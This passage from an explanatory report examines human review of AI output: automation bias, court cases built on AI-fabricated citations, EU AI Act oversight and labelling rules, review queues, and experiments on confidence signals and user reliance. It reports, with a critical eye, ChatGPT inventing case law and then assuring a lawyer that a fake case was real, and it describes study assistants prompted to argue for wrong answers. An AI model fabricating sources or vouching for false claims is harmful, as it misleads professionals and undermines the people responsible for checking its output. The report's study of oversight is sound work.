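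*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which an AI error misled pathologists in only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so its errors misled pathologists about 10% of the time. An organisation that wants to know how well its reviewers catch errors needs the 10% figure, because the 0.2% figure would be low for any accurate AI, even if reviewers approved everything.

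There is less evidence from public services. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), on access to food assistance in the United States, cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when it was accurate. How best to combine caseworkers and chatbots remained an open question.

### Showing the reviewer a reliability signal

Reviewers could use a confidence figure to decide which answers to check closely, or as an excuse not to check. The most relevant trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had encouraging results. In it, 72 physicians with AI training each assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour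 for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The colour came from the average rating of three models from different families, not from ChatGPT's own confidence, so it could turn red when ChatGPT was confidently wrong. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so either may have produced most of the gain. The result is still better than those for most of the displays described earlier, perhaps because physicians who see a red light can reconsider the diagnosis themselves.

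Explanations are a less promising safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations.

Designers could ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the AI's. This takes little time for a birthday, which the reviewer can look up on the staff page, but a lot for a ten-page report. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that compared using AI for the first opinion with using it for the second. Both did better than conventional resources, but physicians working with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

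### Two court filings

A professional reviewer can approve a document without checking its sources, as happened in the American case *Mata v. Avianca*. A lawyer named Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief, which cited decisions that did not exist, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions opinion of June 2023, LoDuca had checked the text for flow and major grammatical errors but had read none of the cases, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. The airline's lawyers discovered the problem when they couldn't find the decisions.

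In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline, and colleagues at another firm put its contents into a brief without knowing that AI had been used. Michael Wilner, the special master who handled the dispute for a federal court in California, found that about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. Apparently nobody at either firm had checked the citations. When Wilner asked about two of them, the lawyers removed those two and filed a corrected brief that still contained other AI errors.

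These reviewers missed the fake citations because they never looked them up, which would have taken a few minutes each. A rule requiring the reviewer to attach a copy of every cited decision would probably have stopped both briefs, but a checkbox marked "reviewed" would not have. The second case also shows that it is dangerous to assume a flagged error is the only one.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The category includes certain systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, so an ordinary chatbot that answers questions about birthdays doesn't fall under this article. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

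- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

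The article doesn't specify how many outputs someone must check or what share of errors they should catch. Its provision on automation bias requires only that people be able to remain aware of it, but the physicians in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training. An organisation that wants oversight to work has to measure it, for example by planting a few known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewers find.

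The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

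### Errors outside the queue and delays inside it

In the invented example, 40 of the 52 errors that get through never reach a reviewer, because the model was too confident for the software to select them. Better reviewers can't catch these errors, but a different signal may find some. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared ways of choosing which answers to financial questions people should review. When people could review 20% of the answers, a probe on the model's activations caught 7.5 percentage points more of the errors than P(True) for one model and 12 points more for another. For a third, Llama-3.1-8B, the probe did no better than a combination of signals from the model's output, and the probe found only 26% of the confident errors.

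Review also takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI draft. At that rate, reviewing 200 answers would take 15 hours, and reviewing all 1,000 would take 75. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit AI drafts before sending them. It also found that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt their workload was lighter.

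Waiting times grow much faster than the workload. A reviewer who needs 4.5 minutes per answer can handle about 13 an hour. If eight arrive each hour, a standard queueing formula gives an average delay of about 11 minutes, including the review itself. If 12 arrive, the delay is about 45 minutes. The formula assumes that answers arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. A 45-minute delay may be acceptable for a question about a library catalogue, but not for a question from a patient who is about to take a pill.

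*Queue &amp; AI* (2026) models a feedback loop in which reviewers under pressure check less. Checking takes time and lengthens the queue, and reviewers with a full queue check only the riskier drafts, so more drafts go out unread. In the model, reviewers check more when errors have worse consequences or when review is more effective. These results are theoretical and don't come from observing real reviewers, but they imply that a cut-off that worked in a quiet trial could fail on a busy day.

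Fatigue may make this worse. The physicians in Pakistan had only six cases and those in the simulation by Biro and colleagues had 18 messages, so neither study shows how carefully someone reads the two-hundredth answer of the week. A queue sorted by confidence has the advantage that errors are more common in it. In the example, 30% of its answers are wrong, compared with 10% overall, and in the visual-search experiment described earlier, people missed far fewer targets when targets were common.

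### Telling the user what someone checked

After review, the person who asked may still see only a date. Adding a badge that says "reviewed by a human" can mislead them, because the software sends reviewers the hardest answers, which may still be less reliable after review. In the example, reviewers leave 12 errors among the 200 answers they check, so 6% of the reviewed answers are wrong, compared with 5% of the 800 that nobody checked. If reviewers caught only 30% of the errors, 21% of the answers with a badge would be wrong.

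A useful notice says what the reviewer compared with what, and leaves the rest unclaimed.

| What happened | What the user could read |
|---|---|
| A pharmacist compared the dose with the current leaflet | "A pharmacist checked this dose against the leaflet on 3 October." |
| A librarian checked one fact in a biography | "A librarian confirmed the birthday. Nobody has checked the rest." |
| The reviewer found no evidence either way | "We looked for a birth record and couldn't find one." |
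| The answer never entered the queue | "No one has checked this answer." |

The trials above didn't test such notices, and users could come to ignore them. But a precise notice also puts pressure on the reviewer, who can't honestly sign the first notice without opening the leaflet.

EU law does not require a notice of this kind, and one of its rules can leave readers with less information. Since 2 August 2026, organisations have had to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the reviewer must examine the substance and have relevant knowledge, and that checking spelling or grammar doesn't count. LoDuca's reading of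 the *Mata* brief would not have met this standard. A publisher that meets it can remove the only sign that AI wrote the text, and readers won't learn who checked it or how unless the publisher tells them.

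## Testing whether users decide better

A badge, a hedge or a coloured birthday is worth adding only if people make better decisions with it. To find out, a developer has to give people the finished system, record which answers they accept, and mark those answers right or wrong. For yes-or-no questions, three rates describe the result:

overreliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

underreliance = right answers rejected / all right answers

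final accuracy = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) / all answers

When a question has only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one counts as a success because it leaves only the right one. Suppose an AI answers 100 such questions and gets 70 right.

| | No signal | With a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 | 50 |
| Right answers rejected | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 | 10 |
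| Wrong answers rejected | 12 | 20 |
| Overreliance | 60% | 33% |
| Underreliance | 14% | 29% |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 70% |

The signal nearly halved overreliance, but users ended up with fewer right answers. They would have done as well by accepting everything the AI wrote. They got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers grew from 26 to 38 percentage points. But right answers were more than twice as common as wrong ones, so the extra caution led users to reject 10 more right answers and only 8 more wrong ones.

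Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much is lost through each kind of mistake. If an editor has to pay £50 to correct each wrong answer they accept, and loses a fact worth £10 with each right answer they reject, the signal saves 8 × £50 − 10 × £10 = £300. If checking costs 50p a minute, that saving would pay for up to six extra minutes per question. In a pub quiz, where both mistakes lose one point, the signal would lose two points overall, even if using it took no time.

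### Why not just ask people whether they trust it?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Someone may trust a system highly because it usually agrees with them, or use a system they distrust because they have no alternative.

Users' trust ratings can also change without a change in their behaviour, and vice versa. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in AI answers about research papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model significantly less when using it, but their reliance didn't change significantly. In the experiment on clarifying questions by Zheng and colleagues, participants who answered the questions accepted more faulty recommendations, while their ratings of general trust stayed about the same.

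Trust may be a crude measure of how well uncertainty displays work. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found that stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. This broadly agrees with the earlier finding that admitting doubt does little to reduce trust, but it doesn't show whether people decide well.

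Users' confidence in their own answers is no better a guide. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of questions right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose, but the explanation didn't make them more accurate.

A test report should include user satisfaction in addition to the three rates, because people may switch off a feature they dislike.

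### Fewer accepted errors, more rejected right answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three ways of getting people to rely on a language model more appropriately. They recruited 400 Americans online and excluded three who failed attention checks. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After answering alone, participants saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the LSAT questions was wrong.

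One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a fixed reminder to verify it. For a third, the researchers highlighted tokens that the model had given a probability below about 61%, using a stronger colour for those below about 37%. The last group saw an argument for an answer without being told the answer, so participants had to work it out.

The LSAT results below cover only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

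| | Wrong advice accepted (%) | Right advice rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56 | 34 |
| Fixed reminder | 44 | 29 |
| Highlighted tokens | 38 | 48 |
| Unstated answer | 37 | 42 |

Highlights and unstated answers significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Both also led users to reject more right advice, by 14 and 8 points respectively, though neither increase was statistically significant. The trade-off in the 100-question example therefore looks likely here but isn't proven. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between plain advice and any of the three alternatives.

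The fixed reminder was the only measure with a better overall balance, but participants rated it less helpful than plain advice. The evidence is too weak to conclude that a line of small print is enough, because the improvement was only just significant (p = 0.04), was one of several dozen comparisons, and didn't recur in the jar task.

Participants in the study got 36.0% of the LSAT questions right alone and 46.1% with the model's advice. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, they would have reached only 62.1%, because both were wrong on the remaining questions.

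### Do later reviews agree?

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance on AI and found mixed results. They report that showing the AI's uncertainty was among the measures that had no effect, while those that helped included making people think before accepting an answer.

A larger review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and showing the AI's confidence did not explain which combinations did well. The same researchers have since used AI agents to automate the review process in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but still worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.35). The second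 figure comes from the small minority of comparisons that also measured the AI alone.

Confidence displays can fail to improve decisions partly because people and AI often struggle with the same questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice. Their decisions got no better, because they also did poorly on the cases where the AI was unsure.

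There are exceptions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), adding confidence levels brought people's decisions closer to the AI's when the AI was right and reduced their reliance on it when it was wrong. The amount of uncertainty information may matter too. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice with no, moderate or high levels of this information, and concluded that the moderate level best supported appropriate reliance.

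### A test that can tell a bad signal from a bad display

When highlights fail, the cause may be the highlights themselves or the probabilities behind them. The study by Bo and colleagues can't distinguish these causes, because improbable tokens are a poor guide to errors. Adding two more groups to the usual comparison would help.

| Group | What the display shows | What the result reveals |
|---|---|---|
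| No signal | The answer alone | How people decide without help |
| Real signal | The system's own confidence | What the product would achieve |
| Perfect signal | High confidence on every right answer and low confidence on every wrong one, set from the answer key | The best this display could do |
| Shuffled signal | The real confidence figures, attached to answers at random | The effect of making people more cautious in general |

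Suppose final accuracy is 72% without a signal, 70% with the real one and 90% with the perfect one. Then the display works, and the developer should improve the confidence estimate. If accuracy with the perfect signal is only 74%, a better estimate would help little with this display. People may be overlooking the mark, misreading it or choosing not to act on it. Participants in the perfect-signal group shouldn't know that the signal is perfect, or they would follow it without thinking.

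The test should let people search or ask follow-up questions if real users can, because a warning that an answer may be wrong doesn't give them the right one. It should also measure the AI's accuracy on its own, to show whether the extra time people spend makes the decisions more accurate.

Whether users decide better or worse can depend on the share of AI answers that are wrong. The table applies the acceptance rates from the 100-question example to AI systems of different accuracy.

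| AI answers that are right | Users' accuracy, no signal | Users' accuracy, with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 69% |
| 70% | 72% | 70% |
| 90% | 81% | 71% |

The same signal adds 6 points in the first row and subtracts 10 in the last. Real people would probably adjust their behaviour to a more accurate system, so these figures are only a guide. But the experiments by Bo, Kim and Villavicencio and their colleagues all used advice that was wrong half the time, as in the first row, where caution helps.

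A test with a realistic proportion of wrong answers needs more participants, because each one sees few errors. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 60% to 50% requires about 385 decisions on wrong answers in each group. If each participant sees ten answers and one is wrong, each group needs about 385 people. Detecting the two-point fall in final accuracy takes about 8,000 decisions, or 800 people, per group. The real numbers are higher, because ten decisions by one person provide less information than ten by different people. The experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis averaged 309 participants across all groups, so most could have missed effects of this size.

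Participants also need a reason to care about deciding well. Bo and colleagues paid people $1.28 plus a bonus that averaged $0.07 and could not exceed $0.26, so they had much less at stake than someone who risks a wrong dose or a ruined plaque. The best participants are the people who will use the product, yet 20 of the 22 experiments in the review relied on laypeople or crowdworkers.

Most of those experiments also asked people to answer before they saw the advice. This shows whether the advice changed their minds, but it makes them think harder than someone who goes straight to a chatbot. A developer could have only half the participants answer first.

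Finally, test participants should talk to the live system. Fixed text gives researchers more control, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that conversations with a language model were substantially more persuasive than a static hint giving the model's answer. A test with screenshots may therefore underestimate overreliance.

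### What a single session misses

People might learn over time when to believe an AI, but most experiments end before they can. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the studies in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had a single session of 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies had any condition with feedback.

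Studies with feedback tended to report better results, especially if the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. These comparisons are between different studies, so feedback may not be the cause of the better results.

Jones and colleagues ran experiments that varied whether people received feedback. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant told to argue always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. With feedback after each conversation, people followed the right assistant 67% of the time and the wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Participants had only five conversations and were often unsure about the questions. Still, the result suggests that people won't discover that a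 chatbot is unreliable by using it unless they find out whether its answers were right.

Many users never find out whether an AI's answer was right. Someone who copies a false birthday into a family tree may not hear of the mistake for years. In other cases, the outcome is weak evidence of whether the answer was right. *Missing Pieces* (2024) studied gig drivers who used an AI tool that estimated earnings. Earnings rose and fell with supply and demand, so one bad shift didn't show that an estimate was wrong. A test that reveals the right answer after every question may therefore overstate how well users will learn in everyday use.

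When people do learn of an AI's confident errors, they can keep trusting it less and judging its answers less accurately after the errors stop. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had participants bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI was right, given its stated confidence, and told them the outcome after each of 60 questions. For one group, questions 11 to 15 were all confident errors. This group went on to bet about 5 cents on average and correctly judge whether the AI was right 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the group without those errors.

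After nine confident errors, people's judgement of the AI partly recovered, from 72% correct up to question 40 to 84% afterwards. Their bets rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents, while people who had seen no such errors bet 6.8 cents. Confident errors in mathematics also lowered bets on trivia, so one weak subject can make users rely too little on the system in subjects it handles well.

Dhuliawala and colleagues call these long-term effects, but the average session lasted 6.7 minutes. They suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction. A developer who wants to know whether people still notice an orange mark after a month has to test them then, and keep the no-signal group for comparison.

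### Monitoring after release

An application can record the confidence it displayed, whether the user opened a source, and whether they copied or changed the answer. These records don't show which answers were right. A rising acceptance rate could mean that the model has improved or that users have stopped checking, so people need to regularly grade a random sample of answers for correctness and recompute overreliance and underreliance from that sample.

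Complaints and corrections can't replace the sample, because they come only from users who notice an error. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants accepted 92% of the faulty paragraphs in which they said they had noticed nothing wrong, and 24% of those in which they said they had noticed the fault.

The sample should include enough answers at each confidence level to detect a drop in accuracy. If answers marked 90% confident used to be right 90% of the time, checking 100 of them will usually detect a fall to 80%, but will more often than not miss a fall to 85%. Checking 400 would detect the smaller fall too.

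Before releasing a model update, the developer has to repeat the calibration checks described earlier, including some questions that the new model can't have seen in training. But users have learned from the old version how often answers marked "90%" are right. If the mark becomes less reliable, they will overrely on it until they notice, and then may stop believing it altogether. Releasing the update to a random 5% of users first would show how it changes their decisions while the rest still have the old version.

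### Testing measures in combination

A product usually combines several measures, and testing each alone can give the wrong answer about their combined effect. A factorial design tests every combination. For example, a developer might test a model trained to state its confidence honestly, with and without marks on the screen.

| Final accuracy | No marks | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72% | 70% |
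| Confidence training | 73% | 78% |

The marks lower accuracy by 2 points with ordinary training but raise it by 5 points with confidence training. A developer who first tested the marks with ordinary training would therefore drop them. The difference between the two effects, 7 points, is called the interaction. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting an equally large average effect of either measure, so developers should test only the combinations they might release.

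Training may also change the model's answers. If the retrained model gets more questions right, users can make better decisions even if they ignore the confidence marks. Researchers could check for this by reporting how accurate each model is without users, or by running a second test in which both versions give the same answers and differ only in their stated confidence.

None of the user experiments described above tested changes in training and interface in combination. Jones and colleagues came closest in their third experiment, which varied whether the advice was helpful, whether there was feedback, and whether the advice came in a conversation or as a static hint. But they changed the assistant's behaviour with a prompt, so the experiment can't show how a display would work with a model trained to express uncertainty.
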